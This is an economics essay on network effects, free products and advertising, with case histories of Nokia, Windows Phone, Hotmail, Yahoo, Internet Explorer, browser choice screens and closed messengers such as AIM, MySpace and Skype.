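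The leader can also outbid rivals for distribution, because it earns more from each user. Suppose advertisers pay the leader 40 dollars a year per user but pay a smaller rival only 25, because it reaches fewer people and knows less about them. After costs of 3 dollars per user, the leader can offer a phone maker up to 37 dollars for each user gained by being the default, and the rival only 22. The leader would outbid the rival even if users liked both products equally.

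Weyl and White (2014), in *Let the Right "One" Win*, think that economists exaggerate these obstacles. They point out that many leaders with large networks have fallen, among them the search engine AltaVista and the social network MySpace. They argue that an entrant doesn't have to wait for users to coordinate, because it can subsidise its first users and recover the money later. It can also tie the subsidy to the size of its network. In the messaging example, it would pay the first person slightly more than 5 and pay less as others joined, reaching zero at the 31 percent threshold. In Weyl and White's models, a more efficient entrant that is otherwise similar to the incumbent can always win this way, however strong the network effect.

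Weyl and White argue that subsidies can help an entrant overcome network effects if it has enough capital to keep paying them until its network is large enough. Their examples include Amazon's unprofitably low prices, Uber, and the taxi apps that Alibaba and Tencent promoted in China by subsidising both drivers and passengers. Customers normally pay for something in these cases, so the firm has a price it can cut. A new messenger can't undercut a free rival without handing out cash, which would attract people who sign up for the money and never send a message. Weyl and White make a strong case against the claim that network effects alone protect a worse product, but subsidies are hardest to use in markets where the leader is already free.

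### Advertising, privacy and attention as a price

People who pay no money for a service usually give something else, and economists disagree about what to call it. According to the OECD note, some hold that users give up nothing that counts as a price, since advertisers pay for the service. Others treat data and attention as the price, and cite a 2016 study by Kummer and Schulte which found that cheaper mobile apps collect more data. A third group treats heavy advertising and weak privacy as low quality. This third approach is the easiest to use here because it lets us compare free products as we would any others, by how good they are for the user after subtracting what the user dislikes.

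Data collection is harder to judge than advertising because its effects are mostly invisible to users. Some people also like what firms do with their data, such as improving recommendations. *Is Loss of Privacy the Price that Consumers Pay for Otherwise Free Online Services?* (2022) concludes from a model that users would generally prefer more privacy than the level that is most profitable for a firm, even if advertisements then matched their interests less well. Users can act on this preference only if a rival offers more privacy and they notice it. The OECD says the search engine DuckDuckGo competes on privacy, and reports that some people left WhatsApp over privacy when Facebook announced it was buying the service.

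A newcomer can undercut a free leader by showing fewer advertisements. Facebook did this when it launched at Harvard with none. But this is expensive. Suppose the leader earns 40 dollars per user from advertisements that annoy each user as much as a 6-dollar fee would. A rival without advertisements then gives up 40 dollars of revenue per user to offer a benefit worth 6 dollars.

More competition doesn't always reduce advertising. In the standard model that Belleflamme and Peitz describe, each person uses one service, and services compete by carrying fewer advertisements. When people use several services, known as multi-homing, a service that drives someone away with advertisements may lose only part of that person's time, because a rival already had the rest. In some models, two services therefore carry more advertising than one would. So multi-homing helps rivals get started but can also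 weaken the pressure to treat users well.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the FTC argued that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had in effect raised a hidden price by showing more advertisements. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* quotes the judge, James Boasberg, writing that the effect of advertisements depends on "not only their number but also on their quality and relevance". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the court accepted evidence that Meta's apps had improved, and that this let the company show more advertisements.

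This is how an ordinary price works, since a firm with a better product can charge more for it. A firm whose users can't easily leave can also charge more, so we can't tell from a rising advertising load which explanation is right. The court also found that almost nobody would pay for a version of Meta's apps without advertisements. That suggests most users would rather see the advertisements than pay the fee, but they may still mind them. In the example above, a firm would need to charge about 40 dollars a year to replace the lost revenue, and a user who would pay at most 6 dollars to avoid the advertisements would refuse.

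AI assistants now offer both ad-free plans and plans partly supported by ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) predicts that if advertising became more profitable, the partly ad-supported plans would get cheaper and the ad-free ones more expensive.

### Where free was not enough

Since most consumer software is free, most of the failures were free too. AltaVista, MySpace and Google+ were all free. Netscape at first earned about a third of its revenue from users of its web browser. It later gave the browser away but still lost the market to Microsoft, whose browser was also free. Being free gave none of these products an advantage over rivals that were also free.

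Windows is the clearest case of a paid product that has stayed dominant. Linux is a free operating system, yet it has never come close to displacing Windows on ordinary desktop computers. Most people need particular programs, and developers wrote those programs for Windows because most customers used it. Someone who moved to Linux would save the price of Windows but lose some of the software they had bought the computer to run. Many people also never see a separate price for Windows, because the computer maker buys the licence and includes it in the price of the machine.

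## Case histories: Nokia, Microsoft and the smartphone

Schmidt's list of fallen leaders includes both Nokia and Microsoft, which failed in smartphones for different reasons. Nokia had about half of the world's smartphone sales and lost them to phones that people liked better. Microsoft then released a phone system that reviewers admired, but few people bought it. On the desktop, Microsoft had profited from the stock of Windows programs, but it had no comparable stock on phones.

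### From half the market to 3 percent

The Finnish company Nokia made 40 million of the 71 million smartphones sold in 2006, or 56 percent, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia leads in smartphones, Linux rising* (2007). Smartphones were still only 7 percent of all mobile phones. Domain-b's *Global smartphone sales growth declines to 3.7 per cent in 4Q2008* puts Nokia's share at 49.4 percent in 2007 and 43.7 percent in 2008. Nokia's sales rose slightly, from 60.5 million smartphones in 2007 to 60.9 million in 2008, but the market grew by 14 percent. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) gives Nokia's share as 39 percent in 2009 and 34 percent in 2010.

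Most of Nokia's smartphones ran the Symbian operating system, which had 62.3 percent of smartphone sales in the last quarter of 2007, according to Gartner (2009). By the second quarter of 2013 it had 0.3 percent, as BetaNews' *Microsoft claims third place in the smartphone race as BlackBerry hits reverse* (2013) shows. By then Nokia had moved to Microsoft's system and was selling its new phones as Lumias. Microsoft (2013) reported sales of 7.4 million Lumias in that quarter, about 3 percent of the 225.3 million smartphones sold worldwide.

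| Period | Nokia's share of smartphone sales (percent) | Source | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 56 | RCR Wireless | |
| 2007 | 49.4 | domain-b | Apple launches the iPhone in June |
| 2008 | 43.7 | domain-b | Apple opens its App Store in July; the first Android phone goes on sale in October |
| 2009 | 39 | Vuori and Huy | Nokia launches the N97, meant to beat the iPhone |
| 2010 | 34 | Vuori and Huy | Nokia launches the N8 in October, a year later than planned |
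| April to June 2013 | About 3 | Microsoft and BetaNews | Nokia agrees in September to sell its phone business |

In February 2011 Stephen Elop, who had left Microsoft to run Nokia a few months before, sent the staff a memo comparing the company to a burning oil platform. Engadget published the full text in *Nokia CEO Stephen Elop rallies troops in brutally honest 'burning platform' memo* (2011). Elop wrote that Apple's share of phones costing more than $300 had risen from 25 percent in 2008 to 61 percent in 2010, and that Android had just overtaken Nokia in smartphone volume. "The battle of devices has now become a war of ecosystems", he wrote. He used "ecosystem" to mean a phone and its apps, developers and online services.

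Three days after the memo leaked, Nokia announced an alliance with Microsoft. Elop and Ballmer (2011) promised in *Open Letter from CEO Stephen Elop, Nokia and CEO Steve Ballmer, Microsoft* that Windows Phone would be Nokia's main smartphone system. In September 2013 Microsoft agreed to pay 5.44 billion euros for the phone business and a licence to Nokia's patents, and Nokia completed the sale the following April (Nokia, 2014). In July 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mostly in phones (Microsoft, 2015). The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft to cut 7,800 jobs in restructuring move* gives the purchase price as $7.3 billion, so the write-off exceeded the price.

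Nokia lost about 15 points of market share in the three years to 2010, then declined faster after the memo, losing nearly all the rest in two and a half years. Symbian's share was down to 5.9 percent by the middle of 2012. Nokia probably caused some of the later loss itself by telling customers and developers that Symbian had no future. Communities Dominate, a blog fiercely critical of Elop, cites a report that he conceded at a shareholders' meeting that the memo had hurt Symbian, while insisting that the system was already in decline. One of the top managers whom Vuori and Huy interviewed had kept quiet about Symbian's faults for fear that admitting them would hurt sales. Because buyers' expectations can reduce a product's sales as well as sustain them, the losses before 2011 are better evidence about the quality of the phones.

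### Why Nokia's lead protected it so little

Because phone networks interoperate, someone who bought an iPhone in 2007 could still call and text every Nokia owner, so nobody had to wait for friends to switch. The network effect was close to zero, unlike in the earlier messaging example, and the main obstacle to switching to a better phone was having to learn new menus and copy contacts. Someone whose old phone was wearing out had to do part of that anyway.

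The market was also growing so fast that Nokia's existing customers soon made up a small part of it. People bought about 193 million smartphones in 2006 and 2007 together, and 968 million in 2013 alone, according to Gartner (2014). Many of these later buyers were choosing their first smartphone, so they had no Symbian phone to give up.

Symbian had a network effect of its own, at least in principle, because outside developers wrote programs for it. In November 2008, when reporters asked about Android, Nokia's chief executive replied that the company had had a platform and applications for ten years. If the number of existing users had mattered much for apps at that time, Symbian should have had a large advantage, since it still had 47 percent of smartphone sales that quarter, more than twice the share of any rival. But developers inside and outside Nokia generally found Symbian hard to work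 with, according to Vuori and Huy, and its apps seem to have kept few people from switching to other phones.

The first iPhone was better than Nokia's phones by some measures and worse by others. It lacked 3G, the faster mobile data connection that Nokia's N95 already had, and some of Nokia's middle managers called it a bad phone for that reason. But it had a large touch screen and software descended from Apple's Mac computers, and people found it much easier to use for anything beyond calls. Nokia was ahead in radio technology, the phone industry's old measure of quality, but buyers turned out to care more about the software.

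Sales from the iPhone's first year are the best evidence of its quality, because Apple had not yet opened the App Store. Apple sold only 3.3 million iPhones in 2007, or 2.7 percent of the market. Sales reached 11.4 million in 2008, but Apple opened the store in the same month that it launched a faster model, the iPhone 3G, in 26 countries, so the sales figures don't show how many buyers came for the apps.

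After that, phones had a strong indirect network effect through their apps. When the iPhone arrived, Nokia had little to keep its customers from switching, but later challengers to Apple and Google also had to make up for having fewer apps.

### Why Nokia did not respond in time

One Nokia middle manager told the management scholars Vuori and Huy that the company had fairly good specifications of the iPhone about a year before its launch. Another recalled that the chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. To find out why so little came of these warnings, Vuori and Huy interviewed Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, as well as outside experts, between November 2012 and February 2014. They held 76 interviews, averaging about 80 minutes each. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and compared the answers with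 internal documents and press reports.

"Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process", a study of Nokia's failure in smartphones, argues that fear kept accurate information from travelling up the company. Top managers feared rivals and investors, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers feared their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and colleagues who competed with them for money and staff. They promised dates they did not believe in, because a manager who objected could lose the project to someone more optimistic. One recalled supervisors asking for the points on a chart to be moved to make progress look better. The top managers knew too little about software to see through these reports.

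Nokia kept its engineers busy adapting Symbian to 40 or 50 phone projects a year and never gave them time to rebuild it. Its first touch-screen phone came out about a year and a half late. A top manager called the N97 a "total fiasco".

These accounts come from people looking back on a famous failure, and both groups had an interest in blaming the other. Vuori and Huy showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 accepted it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers, but only 37 replied, 34 of them in agreement, so the views of the other 294 are largely unknown. Some of the evidence predates the failure, such as a 2007 Finnish newspaper article on fear driving Nokia's staff to join unions.

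So the fear was probably real, but its effect on the phones is harder to establish. Vuori and Huy acknowledge that Steve Jobs also frightened his subordinates at Apple, but argue that they couldn't mislead him because he understood the technology. Under the same managers, Nokia also kept making dozens of successful cheaper phones, which needed less advanced software. This points to weak software skills at least as much as to fear, since weak skills could have delayed the high-end phones even if everyone had spoken freely.

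### A phone system that reviewers liked

Microsoft released Windows Phone 7 in October 2010. Engadget's *Windows Phone 7 review* (2010) rated its touch response as probably the best apart from the iPhone's, and its keyboard as better than Android's standard one. Gizmodo's *Windows Phone 7 review* called its user interface the "most polished UI this side of the iPhone".

But it was also unfinished. It had no copy and paste, and a game had to reload from the beginning if the owner locked the screen, which Engadget found "nearly unforgivable". The reviewer Walter Mossberg, in eWeek's *Microsoft Windows Phone 7 Is OK, but Has Holes, Reviews Say*, listed other missing features, including video calling, that the iPhone and Android phones already had. At launch, then, Windows Phone was pleasant to use but not better overall than its rivals.

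Windows Phone also had far fewer apps. In April 2012 it had about 70,000, compared with 400,000 for Android and 600,000 for Apple's devices, according to Greenemeier's *Microsoft Reaches into Purse for Apps*. A user needs only a small fraction of 70,000 apps, and the store had Facebook, Netflix and Angry Birds. But it lacked the music service Pandora, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Building an app universe comes at a price for Microsoft*.

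A few missing apps can put off most buyers. Suppose the store has 95 percent of the apps that people rely on, and each buyer relies on 20 of them. If the missing apps are random, only about 36 percent of buyers will find all of theirs. A reviewer for Time admired the phone but wrote, "I would never, ever buy this phone", because of the apps.

Developers had good reason not to make apps for Microsoft's phones. If 1 percent of the people who bought a phone in 2012 used a certain app, and each earned its developer $1, Gartner's sales figures for that year imply that the app would bring in about $4.5 million on Android and $169,000 on Microsoft's phones. Converting the Android app would be profitable if it cost $60,000 but not if it cost $600,000.

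Microsoft paid some developers to build popular apps for Windows Phone, and Fortune's *How many iPhone app developers can Microsoft buy?* (2012) gives a range for what such apps cost to build. The payments began before Windows Phone 7 went on sale. Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft pays for Windows Phone 7 apps* (2010) lists free phones and tools, cash towards development and marketing, and guaranteed revenue in selected cases. Foursquare, a location-sharing app, took the money, and its head of business development said it would "probably not" have built the app otherwise, according to PhoneArena's *Microsoft is still directly funding app developers*. Microsoft and Nokia also put $23 million into a joint programme for developers.

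Microsoft's payments to developers were close to the subsidy strategy that Weyl and White recommend to an entrant. Microsoft could easily afford them. Paying $600,000 each for a thousand apps would have cost $600 million, less than a tenth of what it later wrote off. But GeekWire noted that the money didn't always persuade developers, because they were short of time as well as funds. Paying for the first version also doesn't make later updates worthwhile, so a developer who expected Windows Phone to stay small had little reason to keep updating an app.

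Microsoft's share of worldwide smartphone sales rose from 2.5 percent in 2012 to 3.2 percent in 2013, roughly the peak for Windows Phone. All systems other than Android and Apple's iOS had a combined share of 0.8 percent in 2016 and 0.1 percent in 2017, according to Gartner (2018).

The app gap is a convincing explanation for Windows Phone's failure, but the case doesn't prove that users were locked in. Strictly, lock-in requires that people would all have been better off on Windows Phone, but reviews described it as about as good as its rivals in some respects and behind in others. Even with equal numbers of apps, many people would have had no reason to switch.

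### Free software, operators and delay

Android's success may have had as much to do with phone makers as with phone users. Google released the system as open-source software, so manufacturers could use it without paying a licence fee, though those that wanted Google's own apps had to sign contracts that courts later examined. Samsung adopted Android, and its share of smartphone sales rose from 4 percent in 2009 to 31.7 percent in the second quarter of 2013. Other makers also preferred Android to Microsoft's system. *Windows Phone shows little market share growth* (l33tdawg, 2013) cites an estimate that Nokia alone made 81.6 percent of Windows phones.

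Android being free therefore helps explain why it spread to cheap phones and why so few makers backed Windows Phone. It doesn't explain the success of Apple, which kept its software for its own phones and took most of the market for expensive phones from Nokia and others. Free software also didn't guarantee success for phone makers. Vuori and Huy note that Samsung was seemingly the only established maker to prosper after the change.

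Mobile operators had their own reasons to back Android. In the United States only AT&T sold the iPhone until early 2011, so its competitors needed another smartphone to sell, which probably helped Android early on. Windows Phone offered operators much less, because by 2011 they already had Android as an alternative to the iPhone. This was true even of Windows phones from Nokia, which had long-standing agreements with operators around the world.

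Nokia's slowness is the best documented of these explanations, and it is compatible with the one based on quality because it is the reason Nokia's phones were worse. Microsoft's lateness and its lack of apps are also hard to separate, because its rivals had used their head start of two or three years to attract developers.

### Hindsight and tangled causes

Before its fall, Nokia was a favourite example of a well-run company. Vuori and Huy cite books from 2008 and 2010 that praised its strategic agility, when it had much the same managers and habits that later writers blamed. Once people know that a company failed, they can usually find a flaw that seems to explain it. Microsoft knew more about Lumia sales than almost anyone, yet it agreed to pay 5.44 billion euros for the business less than two years before writing it off.

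Forecasts from the time help somewhat, because they were made before the outcome was known. In IT Pro's *Nokia's smartphone lead starts to slip*, from March 2009, a Gartner analyst predicted that platforms and their ecosystems would become a major battleground that year. The analyst was right about their importance, and made the prediction while Symbian was still far ahead.

The causes also arrived together. Between 2007 and 2011, buyers got better touch screens, app stores and cheap Android phones, and Nokia publicly gave up on its own operating system. A historian can explain how each change would have drawn customers away, but can't observe what would have happened without one of them. Nor can we learn from famous collapses how often leaders fall when a better rival appears, because few people write books about the leaders that survive.

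Nokia's fall shows that holding half of a market is not enough to keep a company safe. Windows Phone failed to win a place in the market despite good reviews and a rich owner, so those are not enough either. The two cases don't establish that quality wins before apps matter and loses afterwards, because the challengers were not equally good. The iPhone was far easier to use than a Symbian phone, whereas Windows Phone was at best level with the iPhone. Nobody made a phone as far ahead of the iPhone as the iPhone had been of Symbian, so the idea has not had a fair test.

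## Case histories: Hotmail, Yahoo, Internet Explorer and the closed messengers

Nokia lost its lead in smartphones within four years of the iPhone's launch, although its customers had to buy a new phone to switch. Hotmail, Yahoo's search engine and Microsoft's Internet Explorer were much easier to leave, since all three were free and anyone could try a rival in minutes while keeping the old product. Yet they took eight or nine years to lose their dominance. One reason may be that phones wear out, so their owners have to choose again every few years, while someone with a working email address never has to.

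### Hotmail and Gmail

Hotmail opened in 1996 as one of the first email services that ran in a web browser, and Microsoft bought it a year later for an estimated $400 million (Scott, *New Global Email Leader*, 2012). By June 2004 it had 170 million visitors a month. *Hotmail Strikes Back* (Directions on Microsoft, 2004) lists the storage limits at the time as 2 megabytes for a free Hotmail account and 4 for Yahoo Mail. A few photographs could fill either account, so people had to keep deleting old messages.

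On April 1, 2004, Google announced Gmail, with a free gigabyte for each user, about 500 times Hotmail's allowance. Google said in its press release, reprinted in ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service* (2004), that this was enough for 500,000 pages of email. Users could also search their mail as they searched the web, so with that much space they could keep everything and look it up later. According to Legaltech News, many journalists took the announcement for an April Fool's joke.

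Microsoft responded within three months by promising free users 250 megabytes (Hicks, 2004, *MSN Hotmail Joins Storage Race*). Blake Irving, the Microsoft vice president responsible, told reporters that "Our users have not cared about storage" (Arab News, *Hotmail Counters Yahoo With More E-Mail Storage*). Irving may well have been right about what users said, since people who had always deleted their mail had little reason to ask for an archive until they had used one. Microsoft did not release its full redesign of Hotmail until May 2007, after nearly two years of testing (Directions on Microsoft, 2007, *Hotmail Relaunched*).

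Email is an open standard, so people who moved from Hotmail to Gmail could still email all their contacts, and the main obstacle was giving up the old address. They could do that gradually, over years, by opening a Gmail account, giving the new address to friends first, and checking the Hotmail account now and then for messages from the bank.

Google limited the number of Gmail users until 2007, when it had built enough data centres to let everyone in. In July 2011 Microsoft still claimed 360 million active Hotmail users, according to Ubergizmo (2012). In October 2012, eight and a half years after Google announced Gmail, the measurement firm comScore counted 287.9 million visitors to Gmail, 286.2 million to Hotmail and 281.7 million to Yahoo Mail. TechSpot's *Gmail finally overtakes Hotmail as world's top email service* notes that comScore left out mobile use. Google's count had reached 425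 million that June, so Gmail probably took the lead earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that Yahoo was still ahead in the United States, with 76.7 million visitors to Gmail's 69.1 million.

Hotmail had over 100 million more visitors when it lost the lead than when Gmail appeared, so most of Gmail's growth must have come from new email users and people who opened a second account. This could be because habit kept existing customers in place, as models of switching costs predict, or because people moved their real correspondence to Gmail and kept Hotmail for junk. Visitor counts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

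Phones helped Google as well. Owners of Android phones needed a Google account to download apps from Google's store, and the account came with a Gmail address. But the quality explanation is strong here, because the gap was large and Microsoft conceded it. MPR News' *Microsoft's Outlook takes aim at Google's Gmail* (2013) reports that Microsoft admitted Hotmail had lost its competitive edge. By then Microsoft was replacing Hotmail with a new service, Outlook.com, and as the challenger it had begun to blame inertia. Its senior director, Dharmesh Mehta, wanted to win over people who had "gotten lazy and comfortable" with their email.

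### Yahoo and Google

Yahoo's position in 2000 depended more on its audience than on its search technology. Its main attraction was a directory of websites compiled by human editors, and it bought ordinary search results from Inktomi. Inktomi answered 50 million queries a day for its clients, compared with 10 million for Google, according to Computerworld's *Google, Claiming Largest Index, Tapped by Yahoo*. Google was then the fifth most used search engine.

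Google ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, which worked better as the web grew too large for editors to list. In June 2000 it announced an index of more than a billion web addresses, with the full text of about half of them. On the same day Yahoo said it would replace Inktomi with Google. In Yahoo's press release, its president, Jeff Mallett, praised Google's "ability to scale with the rapid growth of the Web".

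For the next four years, people who searched on Yahoo got Google's results, which in effect let Yahoo's audience try a future rival. Anyone who liked the results could go directly to Google without transferring any data or persuading anyone else to switch. We can't tell how many of Google's users came this way, because Google was also growing quickly elsewhere.

Yahoo bought Inktomi and in 2004 went back to running its own search engine. In June 2008 it turned to Google again, signing a deal that would have let it show advertisements sold by Google beside its own search results, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Washington State Attorney General's Office reported that the companies dropped the plan after learning that the department and several states would sue to block it. In 2009, nine years after hiring Google, Yahoo agreed to let Microsoft's Bing handle its searches.

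Yahoo never dominated search as Google does now, so its fall is weak evidence of how to dislodge a network monopoly. It does show that a large audience is of limited use to a firm that buys the product its visitors come for from another company. Google supplied Yahoo's search results for four years, which gave it the chance to impress Yahoo's visitors.

A 2020 House Judiciary Committee report cites internal documents from 2005 in which Google executives tracked the default search engines in Internet Explorer and worried that rivals' defaults could hold Google back. A 2006 Google presentation recommended letting users choose a search engine at the start and change it in a few clicks. European regulators later required Google to offer such a choice on Android. In 2014, Yahoo bought the default position in Firefox, and the results are discussed with the experiments on defaults.

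### Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome

Explorer had the highest peak share of these products. After Microsoft beat the Netscape browser, by means that a court later examined, Explorer had 95.73 percent of browser use in June 2004, according to eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* (2004), which cites the measurement firm WebSideStory. Microsoft then had little reason to improve it. Version 6 came out in 2001, and the next version was still only planned in January 2006, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Firefox Held Nearly 10 Percent Share at Year's End* (2006).

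WebSideStory recorded its first fall in Internet Explorer's share, of one percentage point in a month, in the summer of 2004. The fall followed what eWeek's *Internet Explorer loses more market share* calls a series of high-profile security issues. Firefox, a free browser from the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, reached version 1.0 that November. It could open several pages as tabs in one window and blocked pop-up advertisements. By mid-January 2005, Firefox had a 5 percent share and Explorer had 90.3 percent, according to eWeek's *Internet Explorer Use Keeps Falling*.

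Anyone could install Firefox without giving up Explorer, which remained on every Windows computer. Some websites worked properly only in Explorer, but Firefox users could open those in Explorer and keep using Firefox for the rest. This multi-homing made up for the gaps in interoperability.

Even so, the decline was slow. By StatCounter's measure, Explorer's share of worldwide use fell below half in September 2010, to 49.87 percent. Another firm, Net Applications, still put it at almost 60 percent, according to Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010). StatCounter counts page views, which gives heavy users more weight, and they may have left Explorer sooner.

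Google launched its Chrome browser in September 2008. A year later its share was just under 3 percent, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome*. In May 2012 Chrome took first place with 32.43 percent, ahead of Explorer with 32.12 and Firefox with 25.55, according to StatCounter (2012). This was less than four years after Chrome's launch and eight years after Explorer's peak.

Chrome was fast, but Google also had a way to advertise it that Mozilla lacked. eWeek reported that Google's home page had a link and an advertisement for Chrome in the corner, four years after a Google executive had promised there would never be banner advertisements there. Sony installed Chrome on new computers, though analysts told eWeek that the deal gave Google only a toehold. The technology site OSnews complained that Chrome, "an otherwise excellent browser", came bundled with Adobe's software.

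Firefox is a rough comparison for Chrome. It took nearly six years to reach a 31.5 percent share, which Chrome matched in under four. But Firefox had already shown millions of people that they could change browsers, so we can't credit the whole difference to Google's home page.

The American antitrust case may deserve some of the credit for Internet Explorer's decline. Ennis (2021), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, pieced together Explorer's quarterly share from 1996 to 2012 and looked for when its trend changed. The best fit was the last quarter of 2002, when a court approved a settlement that restricted how Microsoft could tie its browser to Windows. Ennis considers this consistent with the law working in the long run.

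The evidence for that reading is weak. When a share climbs above 90 percent and later falls, a test that allows one turning point will put it near the top, whatever caused the fall. WebSideStory recorded no decline until 19 months after the settlement, when the security problems came to light. The settlement may have mattered more later, because it barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers, such as Sony, that installed rival browsers.

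### The European choice screen

The European Union went further and made Microsoft ask people which browser they wanted. Opera, a small Norwegian browser company, complained to the European Commission in 2007. Microsoft settled in December 2009, agreeing to show a choice screen for five years to European Windows users whose default browser was Internet Explorer. The screen appeared in March 2010 and listed the five leading browsers in random order, according to Datamation.

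The Commission considered the browser choice screen a success. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). That December, Firefox overtook Internet Explorer in Europe, with a 38.11 percent share to Explorer's 37.52 percent. In StatCounter's *Firefox overtakes Internet Explorer in Europe in browser wars* (2011), the company's chief executive said the agreement was probably having an effect. Chrome had made most of the gains, rising from 5.06 to 14.58 percent in a year.

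But Explorer was losing users everywhere. Vasquez Duque's *Active Choice vs. Inertia?* (2023) compared Europe with other developed countries that had no browser choice screen, and attributed to the screen a fall in Explorer's share of only 1.4 to 2 percent. His *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025) compared Europe with all other high-income countries over the first year and found an effect of 2.1 percent, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 3.6. Both estimates assume that, without the screen, Explorer's share would have followed the same path in Europe as elsewhere, which is reasonable given the worldwide decline.

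The 84 million downloads and the 2 percent can both be right. Many who downloaded a browser would have switched anyway, and others tried a new one and went back. By 2010 Firefox had also spent five years winning over the people most willing to change, so those who still had Explorer as their default were the hardest to persuade.

Microsoft left the browser choice screen out of a Windows 7 update from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it. The European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the Commission's first fine for breaking a legally binding antitrust commitment. Microsoft dropped the screen when the obligation expired in 2014.

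Newer evidence is more favourable to choice screens, at least for small rivals. Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show a browser choice screen on phones. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. They estimated that, from 15 months after the rule took effect, it had raised use by 113 percent on Apple's devices and 12 percent on Android. Apple showed the screen to people who already owned a device, while Google showed it mainly on new ones.

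Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the researchers, and the data cover only Firefox. Vasquez Duque estimates that the same law reduced Chrome's share by less than 2.5 percent. The two findings are compatible, because a browser with 1 percent of the market can double its use while taking at most one point from the leader. A choice screen can therefore help a small rival a great deal and barely affect the leader. In *Beyond Choice Screens*, Mozilla had judged that the earlier Microsoft and Google screens had "very limited effect".

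### Networks that nobody could reach from outside

Email and the web connect people whatever product they use, but AOL Instant Messenger (AIM) let its users write only to one another. AIM still carried roughly half of North American instant messaging in 2006. Microsoft designed MSN Messenger, launched in 1999, so that its users could also reach friends on AIM, but AOL kept changing its servers to block them until Microsoft gave up. This fits Katz and Shapiro's model, in which firms with larger networks tend to oppose compatibility.

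MSN Messenger grew anyway, to about 330 million monthly users in 2009. Its users could exchange messages with Yahoo's messenger from 2006, and in 2008 Google and Yahoo promised to connect their messaging services too (*Companies will also Enable Interoperability Between Their Instant Messaging Services*, 2008). Microsoft still retired MSN Messenger in 2013 and moved its users to Skype, and AOL closed AIM in December 2017.

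Both programs were first developed for desktop computers, where a message reached someone only if they were sitting at the screen. WhatsApp, launched in 2009, ran on a phone that was always on, cost less than text messages, and used the phone's address book to show new users which of their friends already had it. People could install it to reach those friends and use MSN Messenger less and less.

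The size of the old networks also protected them less than one might think, because the 31 percent threshold in the earlier messaging example applies to each user's own contacts. For someone who regularly writes to ten friends, that means four friends.

MySpace lost its lead in a similar way. It was the largest social network when the media company News Corporation bought it in 2005 for $580 million. Facebook, then a year old, was spreading from college to college. Its users went by their real names, and its pages were tidier. A student whose whole college was on Facebook lost little by neglecting a MySpace profile, and could keep both for free. By comScore's count, Facebook passed MySpace worldwide in 2008. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

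Skype, which offered free calls over the internet, had 560 million registered accounts and 124 million monthly users in 2010, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to discontinue Skype after more than 20 years* (2025). Its users could also pay to call ordinary telephones, so the network was never completely closed. Microsoft bought Skype in 2011 for $8.5 billion. But Apple put its own calling program, FaceTime, on the iPhone, and WhatsApp added calls for people who already used it for messages.

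The pandemic gave Skype a chance to recover. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Is Shutting Down Skype After 20 Years* reports that Skype's use rose by 70 percent from February to March 2020, while Zoom gained 1,900 percent in daily users over the first half of the year. Zoom hosts could send a meeting link to people who had no account, so the size of the network hardly mattered. Entrepreneur also mentions complaints about Skype's redesigns, one of which made it look like Snapchat. By 2023 Skype had 36 million daily users, according to TechRepublic's *Skype Will Shut Down on May 5, As Microsoft Shifts to Teams*. The 2010 figure counts monthly users, so comparing the two overstates the fall.

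Microsoft closed Skype on May 5, 2025, and sent its users to Teams, its workplace messaging service. It let them sign in with their Skype names and carried over their contacts and chats. According to Microsoft's instructions, people on Skype and Teams could call each other during the changeover. To move the whole network, Microsoft provided the interoperability that challengers to a closed messenger usually lack.

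### How fast they fell, and to whom

| Leader | Peak or high point | Lost to | Time taken | Interoperability | Help besides quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotmail | 360 million users (2011) | Gmail | 8.5 years from Gmail's announcement | Full | Google accounts on Android phones |
| Yahoo search | Its supplier Inktomi answered 50 million queries a day (2000) | Google | 9 years from hiring Google to giving up its own engine | Not needed | Yahoo's own pages, then paid defaults |
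| Internet Explorer | 95.73 percent (2004) | Chrome | 8 years from the peak, under 4 from Chrome's launch | Nearly full | Google's home page, bundling, a small effect from the EU choice screen |
| AIM | About half of North American use (2006) | Phone messengers and social networks | 11 years to closure | None with its main rivals | Phone address books |
| MSN Messenger | About 330 million monthly users (2009) | Phone messengers, then Skype | 4 years to closure | Yahoo's messenger only | Microsoft moved the remaining users |
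| MySpace | Largest social network (mid-2000s) | Facebook | 4 years from Facebook's launch | None | Launch one college at a time |
| Skype | 124 million monthly users (2010) | FaceTime, WhatsApp and Zoom | 15 years to closure | Paid calls to telephones | FaceTime already on Apple's devices |

The years in the table don't all measure the same thing, and seven cases are too few to support a rule, but interoperability doesn't seem to have made leaders fall faster. It let people leave Hotmail without their friends, but it also meant that those who stayed lost nothing when friends left, so they had no need to hurry. On MySpace, every departure made the site duller for everyone who remained. As the theory of tipping suggests, a closed network can be harder to leave at first but collapse faster once people start leaving.

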